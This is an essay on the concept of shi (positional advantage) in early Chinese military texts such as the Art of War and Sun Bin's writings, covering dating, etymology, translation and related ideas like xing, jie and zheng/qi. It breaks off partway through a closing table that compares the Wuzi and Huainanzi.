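# Strategic potential (shi) and positional advantage in classical Chinese military thought

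## The word shi and the texts that use it

Shi (勢) is a term in classical Chinese military thought for the force or advantage that comes from how things are arranged, beyond the strength of the things themselves. Its best-known image is in the *Art of War*, a thirteen-chapter book traditionally attributed to Sun Tzu, which compares a well-led army to a round stone rolling down a mountain thousands of feet high. The stone is dangerous because of its position on the peak, since it would weigh just as much in the valley.

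Sun Tzu's first readers had practical reasons to care about shi. They lived in the Warring States period (475–221 BC), when rival Chinese kingdoms fought one another until Qin conquered the rest. Mass infantry was replacing the nobility's chariots as the core of an army, command was becoming a profession, and the crossbow gave men with little training a deadly weapon. A general commanding a large army of farmers could not expect every man to be a hero, but he could decide where they stood and when they moved.

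### The books and their dates

The traditional author of the *Sunzi* is Sun Wu, a general who served the king of Wu around 500 BC. Almost everything about his life comes from the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about four centuries later, and most of that is a single anecdote in which Sun Wu drills the king's concubines and has two of them killed for disobedience. The *Zuozhuan*, the main narrative history of the years when he supposedly fought, does not mention him. Chinese scholars began to doubt his existence around the twelfth century.

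In April 1972 archaeologists found two Han dynasty tombs at Yinqueshan, in Shandong province. One held 4,942 bamboo slips and the other 32, according to China Daily's *Yinqueshan Han Tomb and Bamboo Slips Museum* (2015). The larger hoard, which Lewis (2005), in *Writings on Warfare Found in Ancient Chinese Tombs*, dates to the 130s BC, contained a version of the *Art of War* close to the one handed down by later editors, but with its chapters in a different order. It also contained a lost book attributed to Sun Bin. Sun Bin was supposedly a descendant of Sun Wu, and won his greatest victory for the state of Qi around 341 BC. The find showed that there had been two "Master Suns" with a book on war, which made the old theory that Sun Bin wrote the *Art of War* much less convincing.

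The copy on the slips dates from the 130s BC, so it proves that the book existed by then, but not that a general wrote it in 500 BC. China Daily's *Bamboo slips from Han Dynasty on display at Shandong Museum* (2025) goes further than this evidence allows when it credits the slips with ending old doubts about Sun Tzu.

The texts themselves contain better evidence, and the most useful piece is a prophecy. In a chapter discovered in 1972, the king of Wu asks Sun Tzu which of the six clans dividing up the state of Jin will perish first. Sun Tzu answers that the Fan and Zhonghang will fall first, then the Zhi, then the Han and the Wei, leaving Jin to the Zhao. The first three clans did fall in that order, the Zhi in 453 BC, so the author was writing after that date. The rest of the prophecy was wrong, because Han, Wei and Zhao split Jin three ways, officially in 403, and Qin eventually took all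 of it.

Several scholars have concluded from the mistake that he was writing before 403. The historian Li Ling disagrees. He argues that nobody in the late fifth century would have expected Zhao to prevail over Wei, then the strongest state in China, but that the prediction made sense in the early third century, when Zhao was fighting Qin for supremacy. Lewis finds this persuasive, "although by no means decisive", and adds that the Yinqueshan copy of the chapter on spies alludes to an agent whose work succeeded only in 284 BC. Since the newly found chapters look like commentary on older ones, Lewis thinks the book was under way by the middle of the fourth century, if not earlier.

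According to Pinyin.info's *The Art of War* (2008), Victor Mair, who translated the *Art of War* in 2007, holds that the text grew over about seventy-five years, from the mid-fourth century to the first quarter of the third, and that Sun Wu never existed. Other specialists still date most of the text to the fifth century. The later dates look stronger for the parts that can be dated, but those parts are the most likely to be additions, and the chapter on shi contains no prophecy that could help date it.

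Lewis suspects that the writers we call "Sun Tzu" were groups of ambitious scholars who borrowed a famous name to impress a king. He points out that Thucydides and Caesar had commanded armies, while the Chinese treatises read like the work of bookish men looking for a post at court. If he is right, that helps explain why the treatises present shi through many images (water, stones, birds of prey) and hardly any battles.

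### From setting a net to holding an advantage

The modern character for shi has the sign for physical strength, 力, at the bottom, although in military use the word means something distinct from strength. The sign was a late addition, and early scribes wrote only the upper part, 埶. The paleographer Qiu Xigui worked out what 埶 had meant, and Zhou (2019) reviews the evidence in *Mechanical Metaphors in Early Chinese Thought*.

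Diviners of the Shang dynasty recorded their questions and results on oracle bones in the late second millennium BC. The character for shi on these bones shows one or two hands, a tree and the earth, and it means "to plant". In one inscription it refers to planting trees. In others it refers to setting a net for catching animals, as when someone "planted a net in the east" and caught something. One scribe combined the hand, the tree, the earth, the net and an eye, perhaps the animal's, in a single character. The general sense, "to set up", is a small extension of planting a net. Later bronze inscriptions use the word as a verb for setting up a palace and as a noun for the camps that soldiers of the royal armies set up. In bamboo manuscripts of the Warring States period from Guodian, it covers the external norms and institutions that rulers establish to draw out what is in human nature.

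Lu (1999), in *The Notion of Shih (勢) in the Military school of Ancient China*, instead traces the word to "plow". Qiu's case seems better, because it rests on sentences in which the character takes a tree or a net as its object. There is also a dispute about sound. Goldin (2023), in *"Power" in Shangjun shu*, treats it as established that shi comes from *she* (設), the ordinary verb "to set up", and on one reconstruction of Old Chinese the noun is the verb with an *-s* on the end. The sinologist Christoph Harbsmeier has objected to that derivation. The dispute doesn't affect the meaning, since later writers use the two words interchangeably.

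By the Warring States period shi had spread out, and Zhou sorts its senses into four groups:

- setup: circumstance, configuration, deployment
- external device or institution, as opposed to inborn nature or talent
- leverage: positional advantage, power, influence
- momentum: potential, force

The second is close to the original meaning. The third and fourth need explaining, because "a thing someone has set up" is quite different from "power". A passage in the *Huainanzi*, a Han dynasty compendium, helps show how they might connect. Even a clumsy person can step over a six-foot mat laid flat, but a very talented one will struggle to jump the same mat stood on end, although only the setup has changed.

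Zhou's own explanation is that shi gained new meanings because of the crossbow. Until the end of the Spring and Autumn period (the era before the Warring States), shi meant only "set up" or "setup". Around the fifth century BC, the crossbow and a class of professional military men appeared, and these men began to use shi for mechanical setups, particularly the trigger. A crossbow is a setup that holds back a great force until a small movement releases it. Zhou argues that once people had this object in mind, shi came to mean "leverage", like the steady lifting power of a crane, and "momentum", like the sudden release of a crossbow or stone-thrower. Some time after the Warring States, *she* took over the sense "set up", leaving shi with the two new ones.

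He calls this scenario hypothetical and admits that the support for the crossbow step is thin. The dates are part of the problem. His most striking evidence is a bamboo text from the book of Sun Bin that has shi in its title and uses the crossbow to explain the word. Lewis dates the book to the early third century. Sun Tzu also compares shi to a drawn crossbow, in a chapter that may be no older than the fourth century. World History Encyclopedia gives the sixth century as the traditional date of the crossbow's invention, but places its first recorded use in a Chinese battle at Maling in 341 BC, where Sun Bin commanded. These texts prove that military writers linked shi with the crossbow, but they were written after the word's meaning had changed and so can't prove that the weapon caused the change.

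The idea of shi may also not have depended on the crossbow. The Shang hunter's net was already an arrangement that did what its owner could not do by strength. He set it up and left, and the animal caught itself by running into it. In *Subtle and Dangerous*, Zhou (2021) traces *ji*, the word for the crossbow's trigger, which came to stand for any small beginning with a large and dangerous result. In a later lecture, *Hunting and Warfare*, Zhou (2023) returns to how a verb for setting things up came to mean positional advantage and potential.

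Roger Ames, in a 1983 book that predates the wide use of Qiu's discovery, proposed that shi spread in three stages: military writers took it up first, theorists of government borrowed it from them, and Confucians absorbed it last. In the political texts, the advantageous position is an office. Goldin translates shi in the *Book of Lord Shang*, a manual of hard-headed statecraft, as "power derived from one's position", meaning the power a ruler has because he heads a working state. In one line, the kings of old rely on shi and not on strength. Zhou accepts Ames's sequence for the texts that later copyists preserved, but the sequence depends on the military books being older. Ames starts his first stage in the sixth century BC, whereas if Mair's dates are right, the *Art of War* was still growing when political writers were already using shi.

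### What the translators choose

The fifth chapter of the *Art of War* is titled *shi*, and translators have never agreed on how to translate the word. Lionel Giles, whose 1910 version appears beside the Chinese in the Chinese Text Project's *兵势*, chose "Energy". That fits the chapter's image of a torrent fast enough to carry stones along, but it obscures the role of arrangement and makes shi sound like vigor within the troops. Giles also translates the same character in this chapter as "latent energy", "combined energy", "onset" and, where Sun Tzu says that battle has only two kinds of shi, "methods of attack", so readers of the English can't tell that these are all one word.

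Ralph Sawyer titles the chapter on shi "Strategic Military Power", which names the power but not the arrangement that produces it. An army could have strategic military power through size alone, which shi excludes. Michael Nylan's "The Disposition of Power" restores the idea of arrangement, but it invites confusion with the previous chapter, on xing, which Sawyer calls "Military Disposition". The first equivalent in Mair's glossary, reprinted on Pinyin.info, is "configuration". This is the closest to Qiu's "setup" and the most static, since a configuration need not have any effect. Mair also lists circumstances, efficacy, inertia, power, authority and advantage, and calls shi one of the "most ineffable" ideas in the book.

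An amateur translation by lsusr (2021), in *Sunzi's《Methods of War》*, renders shi as "Potential". The word conveys something stored up, but it can also mean a personal quality, such as a recruit's promise, that doesn't depend on where he stands. "Strategic advantage", a common choice among scholars, is the only one of these translations that implies an opponent. This fits Lu's argument that shi is a relative notion in the military writers, but the phrase doesn't specify the source of the advantage, which could just be better weapons.

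The disagreement looks less like carelessness when the translations are matched to Zhou's four groups. "Configuration" fits the first group, "power" and "advantage" the third, and "energy" and "potential" the fourth. The French philosopher François Jullien, who renders shi as "propensity", tries to combine the still and moving senses. No English word does this comfortably, so leaving shi untranslated loses the least meaning.

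Sun Tzu defines several related terms partly in contrast to shi. Xing (形) is form, the visible disposition of an army. In the fifth chapter, courage and cowardice are a matter of shi, while strength and weakness are a matter of xing. Jie (節) is timing, the short, well-chosen moment at which shi is released, as when a falcon strikes. Zheng (正) is the straightforward action that engages the enemy, and qi (奇) is the unexpected action that wins. This qi is a different word from the qi that means vital energy. Empty and solid (虛實) refer to where an army is weak and where it is strong. Sun Tzu compares the solid part of one army meeting the empty part of another to a grindstone hitting an egg. The Chinese word for "solid" is also romanized *shi*, so this pair is best kept in English.

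The chapter suggests two different ideas of power. Sun Tzu writes that zheng and qi are only two, but they combine without end, as five notes make more melodies than anyone could ever hear. Power here seems to lie in having many possible moves, so that the enemy cannot guess which one is coming. Yet the chapter closes with a stone on a steep slope, which can do little but roll down. This leaves it unclear whether power depends on how many things one can do or on where one stands.

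## How a position stores force and releases it

The fifth chapter of the *Art of War* is about shi but never defines it. Sun Tzu explains it with images of a torrent, a striking bird of prey, a drawn crossbow and a round stone on a mountain. In each image, a small effort at the moment of action has a large effect because most of the force comes from another source, which differs from image to image.

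### Torrent, raptor, crossbow, stone

A fast torrent carries boulders along. The same water in a pond would just surround them, so the effect depends on speed, which the water gained by running downhill. In the Chinese text printed by the Chinese Text Project, Sun Tzu calls this swiftness shi. The image has no equivalent of a trigger. The water is already moving, so the general needs to make no further effort, but he can't call it back either. Du Mu, a ninth-century commentator whom Giles translates in his notes, thought the chapter's main lesson was that small forces can achieve great results through sudden rushes. The torrent supports his reading better than the other images do, because they all involve a wait.

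Sun Tzu says a bird of prey can break its victim's body in one blow because of its jie, or timing. He adds that a good fighter's shi is steep (the Chinese word also means "perilous") and his jie is short. The bird stores force through its height above the prey and releases it when it decides to dive. Jie literally means a segment of bamboo, as Zhou notes, and by extension a stretch of time. Du Mu defined it here as judging distance. Giles doubted that this definition suited the crossbow comparison that comes next, and thought Sun Tzu meant the self-restraint that keeps a falcon from swooping until the right moment. The two definitions are closer than Giles allowed, since a falcon that dives from too far away gives its prey more time to move.

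A short jie requires the general to hold back before the blow and endure what the enemy does in the meantime. Giles illustrates this with the battle of Trafalgar, where Nelson's flagship drifted toward the enemy under fire for several minutes without answering, then did terrible damage with a broadside at close range.

Sun Tzu compares shi to a crossbow at full draw and jie to the release of its trigger. The archer stores his own work in the bow by bending it, then releases it with a pull of the finger. Zhou mentions a bronze trigger from a middle Warring States tomb whose blade, the part the archer pulls, is 6.7 cm long. A crossbow suits the comparison better than an ordinary bow because a catch holds the string, so the archer can wait for a target without tiring. Here the trigger, *ji*, represents the right moment, though it usually represents a small beginning. Zhou suspects that *ji*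 got its later sense of "opportunity" from this passage.

Sun Tzu likens shi to a crossbow before the shot and uses a separate word for the shooting. Giles took the point of the comparison to be the force stored in the bent bow, and he complained that none of the Chinese commentators had seen it. Perhaps they missed nothing, and the idea of stored energy simply came naturally to a reader in 1910, but Sun Tzu's wording supports Giles's reading.

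Sun Tzu closes the chapter with a round stone on a mountain. He explains that logs and stones lie still on level ground and move on a slope, and that square ones stop while round ones roll. A teaching site at Bowdoin, an American college, has "When agitated, they move" in place of the slope, which would mean that the general supplies the force by shaking them. The slope is the better reading, because the Chinese word means "precarious", which fits the stone on the mountain. The stone's height stores the force, and a push releases it. By then the general has done most of his work, which was to choose a round stone and find it a steep place. The shape matters as well as the slope, because a square block on the same mountain might never move. Zhou takes the shape to represent the soldiers' own qualities and the slope to represent conditions outside them, and he points out that the commander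 has to manage both.

### The water that illustrates xing

The fourth chapter, on xing (form), ends with an image that seems almost the same, in which the victor sends his men into battle like pent-up water bursting into a deep gorge. In the Chinese text of *Tactical Dispositions* on the Chinese Text Project, the gorge is a thousand *ren* deep, which is also the height of the stone's mountain, and the whole image is called xing. The difference between xing and shi isn't obvious if falling water illustrates the first and a falling stone, in the next chapter, illustrates the second.

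Just before the image of the water, Sun Tzu lists five steps: measurement, quantity, number, weighing and victory. As Zhou explains them, a state's arable land determines its harvest, the harvest determines how many soldiers it can support, and comparing those numbers with the enemy's shows who will win. Sun Tzu likens a winning army to a *yi* weighed against a *zhu*, which by Giles's figures is 20 ounces against a twenty-fourth of an ounce, or 480 to 1. So the water behind the dam stands first of all for an accumulated amount. This agrees with the fifth chapter, where strength and weakness are a matter of *xing*.

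One could describe xing as a side's resources and how it has arranged them, and shi as what will happen when the general sets them in motion. A spy with enough time could draw an army's xing, but to judge its shi he would also need to know where the enemy stands and which way the ground slopes.

Sun Tzu doesn't separate xing (form) and shi neatly. The water he uses to illustrate xing gets its force from the drop into the gorge, much as the stone he uses to illustrate shi gets its force from the mountain's slope, and someone has to breach the dam to release the water. A bamboo text that scholars usually attribute to Sun Bin puts the two words side by side to express a single idea, that everything has too much of one quality and too little of another. The terms seem to be different ways of examining the same army more than separate things it possesses.

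### Where the force comes from

The push supplies very little of the energy that the stone releases. Suppose the stone has a mass of 100 kg and sits 100 meters above the valley, kept from rolling by a lip of rock 10 cm high. Its potential energy is mass times gravity times height, or 100 × 9.8 × 100, which is about 98,000 joules. Lifting the stone over the lip takes 100 × 9.8 × 0.1, or about 98 joules, roughly the work a man does in one hard shove. The shove therefore releases about a thousand times as much energy as it supplies.

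The stone's weight does not affect that ratio, because a stone ten times as heavy would hit ten times as hard but also need ten times the push. The factor of a thousand is 100 meters divided by 10 centimeters, so it comes entirely from the arrangement. This is a fair physical counterpart to the idea that shi is something beyond the strength of the things arranged.

The stone already had the 98,000 joules before the push. If soldiers hauled it up the mountain, they did at least that much work, just as the archer does work when he draws the bow. If the stone was already there, the general gets the energy without his soldiers having to do that work.

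Later military writers recognized both sources. The *Wuzi*, a manual attributed to the general Wu Qi, lists four kinds of *ji*, or trigger. One is terrain, such as a narrow road that ten men can hold against a thousand. Another is sound axles, good oars, drilled soldiers and practiced horses, which take months to prepare, whereas the road is there before the war begins. The *Huainanzi* also counts terrain as a kind of shi, and adds another kind that comes from the enemy's own hunger and exhaustion.

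Real campaigns mostly mix found and prepared advantage. Found advantage takes little effort, but it is fixed in place and the enemy may reach it first. Prepared advantage can travel with the army, though it takes a great deal of effort to create. In 270 BC, according to a story in Giles's notes, the general Zhao She set out to relieve a town under siege by the state of Qin. He stopped after about 12 km, built fortifications for 28 days and made sure that enemy spies saw him doing it. Then he marched for two days and a night and occupied a hill commanding the area before the Qin army knew he had moved. The hill was a found advantage, but he needed the long wait and an exhausting march to reach it first.

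The main limit of the physical analogy is that nobody has identified a conserved quantity in war. When a stone falls, all the potential energy it loses reappears as motion, heat and broken rock. But after a successful charge, an army's soldiers may be too tired to fight again, or they may hold better ground than before and feel invincible.

A stone on a ledge keeps its energy for centuries, but an army on a hill has to eat. Sun Tzu reckons one measure of the enemy's grain as worth twenty of one's own, which gives some idea of how expensive it was to keep an army waiting far from home. An enemy can also move out of the way, unlike the valley floor, and a stone that is already rolling won't turn to follow him.

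### The lever reading

Zhou reads shi as mechanical advantage, like that of a lever, which is a more specific model than a stone on a hill. In his account, the crane represents static leverage, or the advantage of position, and the crossbow represents dynamic leverage, or momentum.

The nearest thing to a theory of the lever in early China is a passage in the *Mohist Canon*, a work by followers of the philosopher Mozi. It describes a beam on a pivot, and Zhou reconstructs it as an experiment that changes one thing at a time:

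- Equal weights in equal positions leave the beam level.
- Extra weight on one side makes that side drop.
- A longer arm on the lighter side can bring the beam level again.
- Equal weights on arms of unequal length make the longer side drop.

In the last step the two weights are equal, and one sinks because of where it hangs. The Mohists called this advantage *quan*, a word that referred to the lever and later came to mean power. The first chapter of the *Art of War* also connects shi with *quan*, in a sentence about how a general creates shi.

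This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that generals had a theory of levers. Zhou (2025), in *New Explorations of the Principle of the Lever in the Pre-Qin Period*, acknowledges that people used levers widely before the Qin dynasty, but that the only known discussions of the principle are a few brief and obscure Mohist passages with no mathematical analysis. Military writers could still draw on the experience of using the tools. The crossbow is the only machine among the images in Sun Tzu's fifth chapter, so the lever reading depends heavily on it.

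A passage in the *Huainanzi* about how a small thing in the right place controls a large one gives this idea some support. A bolt five inches long decides whether a door opens, and a single tree trunk can hold up an enormous roof. The writer concludes that the position of each piece, rather than its size, must explain this. Other examples in the passage give weaker support, since a trunk is bigger than its branches and an arm is bigger than its fingers. Zhou admits that these only show the strong controlling the weak.

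The crane, the crossbow and the door bolt all let a small thing control a large one, but by different means. The crane is a lever, which trades distance for force. To raise a 100 kg stone by 10 cm while pushing with a tenth of its weight, a man has to move the long end of the beam a full meter, so he still does all the work himself. The crossbow's trigger releases energy that somebody stored earlier by drawing the bow. The bolt does hardly any work, but it blocks the door so that people pushing on it can't open it.

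Zhou groups such devices together because ancient writers did, and this seems right as an account of how they thought. But the differences matter to a general because they determine when he has to expend effort. A small garrison in a mountain pass is like a bolt, and it has to stay there for as long as he wants the road closed. A charge downhill is more like a trigger, since he does the work beforehand by getting his men to the top.

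### Sun Bin's crossbow

The best support for a mechanical reading comes from two of the Yinqueshan texts that most scholars assign to Sun Bin. In one, the writer asks how we know that "bows and crossbows are shi". He answers that they shoot from between the shoulder and chest and kill a man a hundred paces away, who never learns where the shot came from.

In the other, the army is the bolt, the general is the crossbow and the ruler is the archer, so the ruler, not the general, decides when to shoot. A bolt flies straight because it has metal in front and feathers behind, so the troops should also be heavier in front. If the two arms of the bow pull unevenly, even a well-made bolt misses, and a good army fails in the same way under a general whose mind is not in balance. If the archer aims badly, everyone else's work is wasted.

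The writer knew how war bolts were balanced. Zhou compares his description with a craftsmen's manual, in which the front two-fifths of a war bolt weigh the same as the rear three-fifths. The same balance may not suit an army. The *Wuzi* describes the army of Qi, the state Sun Bin served, as also having a heavy front and a light rear, and calls it "heavy but not firm".

The two texts are weak evidence that the writer was thinking about stored force, because what survives of them doesn't dwell on the tension in the bow. One is about reach and surprise, and the other is about getting several parts to work together. The idea of stored force rests mainly on Sun Tzu's own line about the drawn crossbow and on the image of the stone at the top of a slope.

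### How the advantage goes to waste

A general can lose the force he has stored by releasing it too early. If Nelson had fired at long range, he would have used his first broadside to little effect. Sun Bin faced the same danger in 341 BC while retreating from his old enemy Pang Juan, a general of Wei. He ordered fewer campfires each night so that Pang would think the army of Qi was deserting and hurry after it. In Du Mu's version of the story, Sun Bin calculated that the pursuers would reach a narrow pass after dark. He had the bark stripped from a tree there, wrote on the trunk that Pang Juan would die beneath it, and hid archers nearby with orders to shoot if they saw a light. They shot when Pang struck a light to read the message.

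Giles thinks Sima Qian's account, in which Pang cuts his own throat after the rout, is probably nearer the truth. Du Mu's version still describes a neat solution to the problem of jie, or timing. A volley at the first men into the defile would have warned the rest, and a long delay might have let their commander through. Under Sun Bin's order, Pang himself gave the signal, so the archers did not have to judge the moment in the dark.

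A fault in the release can do as much harm as bad timing. The *Lüshi chunqiu*, a compendium of the third century BC, says that a crossbow won't shoot if its trigger is out by the width of a grain of millet. Its example is Hua Yuan, a general of Song, who gave his knights a feast of lamb before a battle but left out his charioteer. The next day the charioteer drove him straight into the enemy's ranks. Song lost the battle and Hua Yuan was taken prisoner. Zhou finds the story contrived, and it probably is, but the weakness it identifies is real. Even if Hua Yuan had arranged his army well, one resentful charioteer was enough to ruin it.

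Waiting too long is also wasteful, because the army uses up supplies and may miss its chance to attack. According to Zhou, a smaller army gains the upper hand only for short periods, because the enemy quickly moves to correct the weaknesses in his position. A commander can keep his force ready, like a drawn crossbow, and still lose the target while he waits.

An arrangement may be worth nothing once the enemy has adapted to it, even if every man is still in place. In the sixth chapter, Sun Tzu warns against repeating a tactic that has already won, and says that an army has no constant shi, just as water has no constant xing. An inscribed tree would probably not have fooled a second general of Wei, and a fortified hill is of little use once the enemy has found another road.

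## How the enemy is made weak at the point of attack

A hill gives an army shi only against an enemy who has to come past it. Rest likewise helps only against an enemy who is more tired. A general can therefore gain shi by making the enemy tired, hungry or scattered, without improving his own army. Sun Tzu explains how in the sixth chapter of the *Art of War*, "Empty and Solid".

The chapter begins with two armies heading for the same field. The one that arrives first and waits will be fresh, while the one that arrives second and hurries into battle will be tired. Chinese Text Project's *Military 9*, a chapter of a Tang dynasty encyclopedia, includes a comment explaining that the first army has occupied the ground that offers xing and shi, so its men and horses can rest while they wait. An army can gain this advantage even over an enemy that was its equal the day before.

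Sun Tzu concludes that a good fighter moves the enemy and does not let the enemy move him. He draws the enemy in with bait and keeps him away with threats. He tires a rested enemy, starves a well-fed one, and gets an encamped one to march.

### Ten against one

Sun Tzu then describes how an army can outnumber an enemy of its own size. In Chinese Text Project's *Weak Points and Strong*, which prints the Chinese beside Giles's English, the argument has four steps:

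1. Conceal one's own xing, so that the enemy can't tell where or when the attack will come.
2. Make the enemy show his.
3. Let him spread his army out to guard every place he thinks is in danger.
4. Keep one's own army together and attack one of the parts.

Giles points out that concealment here means giving no sign of one's plans more than staying out of sight. An army in full view can still be formless in this sense if the enemy can't guess where it will go next.

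Sun Tzu recommends four tests to uncover the enemy's form. The general works out the enemy's plans, provokes him to learn when he moves and when he stays still, makes him reveal his dispositions, and skirmishes with him to find out where he has men to spare and where he has too few. Giles's notes illustrate the second test with Zhuge Liang, a commander of the third century AD, who sent his cautious opponent Sima Yi a woman's headdress, hoping to shame him into a fight.

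The third step weakens the enemy. If he strengthens his front, he has fewer men in the rear, and if he strengthens his left, he has fewer on the right. If he prepares everywhere, he is weak everywhere. Sun Tzu redefines the "few" as those who have to prepare against others and the "many" as those who make others prepare against them.

In the last step, "we" are one body and the enemy is divided into ten, so we attack each part with ten times its number. These figures assume two armies of equal size. Zhou considers the difference between an army's total size and its size at one place to be the secret of the whole chapter. In the Taiwanese military article *十則圍之*, Xu Shizong (2016) applies the same idea to a famous line from another chapter, which tells a general to surround the enemy if he has ten times as many men. Xu thinks a general needs this superiority only at the decisive point.

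The third step of the argument is the weakest, because an enemy who doesn't know where the attack will come doesn't have to divide his army. Giles quotes Frederick the Great, who wrote that inexperienced generals try to protect every point, while better ones accept small losses and guard against the decisive blow. An opponent like Frederick would keep his army together and leave most places undefended. Concealment divides an enemy only if he has several things he can't bear to lose. Sun Tzu seems to have known this, since he says that even an enemy behind high walls and deep ditches will come out to fight if one attacks a place he is obliged to rescue.

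### The arithmetic of a divided army

A modern formula illustrates how much a divided army can lose. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester devised it during the First World War, so it is no guide to how Sun Tzu reasoned. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives the derivation. Let R and G be the numbers of red and green soldiers, and let r and g be the rates at which one soldier on each side kills enemies. Each side then loses men at a rate that depends only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

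dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle, which is Lanchester's square law. An army's strength depends on the square of its numbers because extra men kill more of the enemy and also give the enemy more targets, so each man is less likely to be hit.

If the soldiers are equally good, two armies of 10,000 that meet head-on destroy each other. If one army instead splits into ten detachments of 1,000 and the other fights them one at a time, the undivided army has √(10,000² − 1,000²), or about 9,950 men, after the first fight, a loss of 50. After all ten fights it has √(10,000² − 10 × 1,000²), or about 9,487, so it has destroyed an army of its own size and lost about 500 men.

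MacKay shows that splitting an army into N equal parts, which the enemy then fights one after another, divides the army's strength by N. By the same formula, 10,000 men could narrowly defeat an army of about 31,600 split into ten such parts.

The result depends on some strong assumptions:

- Every man can aim at an enemy throughout the fight.
- Nobody tires, runs away or surrenders.
- The detachments never join up, and no reinforcements arrive.

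Sun Tzu's concealment is supposed to secure the third assumption. MacKay notes that if both armies split in half and fight two identical battles at the same time, the result is the same as in one large battle. Division is therefore harmless in itself, but becomes harmful when the other side can bring its whole army against each part. Sun Tzu says that when an army knows neither the place nor the day of battle, its left can't help its right and its front can't help its rear, even if they are only a few li apart (a li was roughly 400 meters).

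The first assumption fits ancient war badly, because with spears and swords only the men at the edge of a crowd can reach an enemy. Lanchester had a separate rule for such fighting, in which strength depends on numbers rather than their square, and *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) likewise assigns a linear law to ancient hand weapons. Under that law, each detachment of 1,000 kills 1,000 men before it dies, so the united army has nobody left after the tenth fight and gains no advantage from fighting the detachments separately.

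Warring States armies had crossbows as well as spears, and ten men can surround one, so the real gain was probably somewhere between what the two laws predict. MacKay reports that the formulas fit data from actual battles poorly, even for the tank battle at Kursk in 1943. Neither law allows for flight, and a thousand men who saw ten thousand coming would often have run.

The best way to distribute an army also depends on the commander's aim. According to *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026), concentrating on a single battlefield is favored, under suitable assumptions, when the aim is to keep as many of one's own men as possible or to get the best ratio of losses. The paper mainly examines a different aim, killing as many of the enemy as possible.

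### Invader and defender

Chinese military writers called an invading army the "guest" and a defending army the "host". According to one of the Yinqueshan bamboo texts, an invader with double the men and a defender with half are evenly matched. Zhou reads this as a ratio of four to one but warns against taking it literally, because "double" and "half" were stock words for describing efficiency. Editors first placed the text in Sun Bin's book. The 2010 edition of the slips moved it to a general group of writings on government and war, according to Yuasa Kunihiro's *「主」與「客」* (2018).

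The writer attributes the imbalance partly to shi. The defender takes up his position first, on his own ground, keeps hold of shi and waits. The invader has to come through narrow passes and other dangers before he can decide how to attack. Sun Tzu, for example, advises a general to let half of an invading army cross a river before he strikes, since the river then divides the enemy. The *Book of Lord Shang* advises against being the "guest", or invader, when the enemy is numerous, according to the Chinese text of *Method of Warfare* on the Chinese Text Project.

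The invader (the "guest") and the defender (the "host") can exchange roles. In a later dialogue that carries the name of the Tang general Li Jing, he tells the emperor how to bring this about. An invader who lives on the enemy's grain no longer has the main weakness of a guest, and a defender who is hungry and worn out has lost the main strength of a host. Li Jing adds that striking at the right moment (jie) matters more than being guest or host.

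In the bamboo text that gives the ratio, the writer also rejects the idea that ratios decide wars. He says that a general who can divide the enemy and check his advance needs hardly any force, while one who can't will find several times the enemy's numbers too few. If numbers decided wars, he argues, one could predict the winner by counting the men with counting rods, and if wealth did, by measuring the grain. This conflicts with Sun Tzu's fourth chapter, where comparing harvests and soldiers shows who will win.

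The two positions are compatible if comparing resources predicts the outcome when neither general outwits the other. Lanchester's formula suggests the same. A general with 10,000 men who counted 31,000 enemies would expect to lose, but the count would mislead him if those enemies were in ten separate camps.

### Difference beats sameness

When an enemy has equal numbers and no exposed detachments, Sun Tzu offers zheng (straightforward action) and qi (unexpected action). The historian Li Ling thinks these differ from empty and solid only in scale. Zhou argues that empty and solid are about amounts, while zheng and qi are about kinds of action. Zhou's distinction seems more useful because it explains how one of two equal armies can have the advantage.

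A zheng attack holds the enemy in place, so that he is facing the wrong way when the qi attack arrives. *Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* (2021) quotes Clausewitz on the same method, which is to attack one point with great superiority while keeping the rest of the enemy's army occupied and uncertain.

Sun Tzu adds that zheng and qi produce each other, like a circle without an end. Presumably he means that if the enemy turn to meet the surprise attack, the attack they turned away from becomes the new surprise. The same troops can therefore be zheng at one moment and qi at the next.

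Another of the bamboo texts applies this to an enemy who has formed a solid circle. The two sides have equal numbers and enough food, and both are afraid. The writer tells the general to divide his army into four or five parts, one of which engages the enemy, pretends to run and lets the enemy see its fear. Sun Tzu's sixth chapter advises the opposite, that the general keep his own army together. Here the enemy has no weak part to attack, so the general accepts the risk of dividing his men to tempt the circle apart.

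A bamboo text on zheng and qi that Zhou assigns to Sun Bin's book states as a general principle that things can't overcome each other if they are the same, so a general uses difference as his qi. Stillness is qi to movement, rest to fatigue, a full stomach to hunger, order to chaos, and many to few. Zhou finds the last pair curious because it brings numbers back into a list about quality. The writer may have regarded numbers as one more respect in which armies differ. The writer also compares the way an expert wins to putting out fire with water, which is useful there because it is used against fire.

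Sun Bin demonstrated the principle at the racetrack, according to Sima Qian's biography of him in Chinese Text Project's *Biographies of Sunzi and Wu Qi*. His patron Tian Ji, a general of Qi, bet heavily on races against the royal family. Each owner had a good, a middling and a poor horse, and the owners' horses were close in speed. Sun Bin told Tian Ji to run his poor horse against the king's good one, his good horse against the king's middling one, and his middling horse against the king's poor one. Tian Ji lost one race, won two and collected a thousand pieces of gold.

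Suppose that the king's horse was slightly faster in each class. Tian Ji would have lost all three races if he had matched the horses class by class. There are six ways to match three horses with three others, and only Sun Bin's wins two races. Sun Bin therefore had to know the king's order in advance, which is why Sun Tzu wants the enemy's form exposed and one's own hidden. If the king had learned Tian Ji's order first, he could have won all three races.

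The race also helps explain why Sun Tzu says that an army has no constant shi. The king has good reason to change his order after losing. If he does, Tian Ji may lose his advantage even if he enters the same horses in the same order. Sun Tzu says that water takes its course from the ground and an army takes its victory from the enemy, so a plan has to change when the enemy does.

Giles translates the phrase as "no constant conditions". He objects to the comparison that follows, with the seasons and the phases of the moon, because their changes are regular, unlike those of war. His objection is reasonable, since an enemy could easily prepare for a general who varied his plans in a regular pattern.

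### Later lists of advantages

Later writers tried to catalog what a general could use. The *Wuzi* lists four kinds of *ji*, or trigger, and the *Huainanzi* lists three kinds of shi and two of *quan*, or lever. The two lists overlap a good deal, and Meyer (2012) describes the *Huainanzi*'s military chapter, from the second century BC, as a synthesis of the whole earlier literature.

| Source of advantage | *Wuzi* | *Huainanzi* |
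|---|---|---|
| Morale | *Ji* of vital breath: the deployment of a whole army depends on one man | Shi of vital breath: a bold general and soldiers who enjoy battle |
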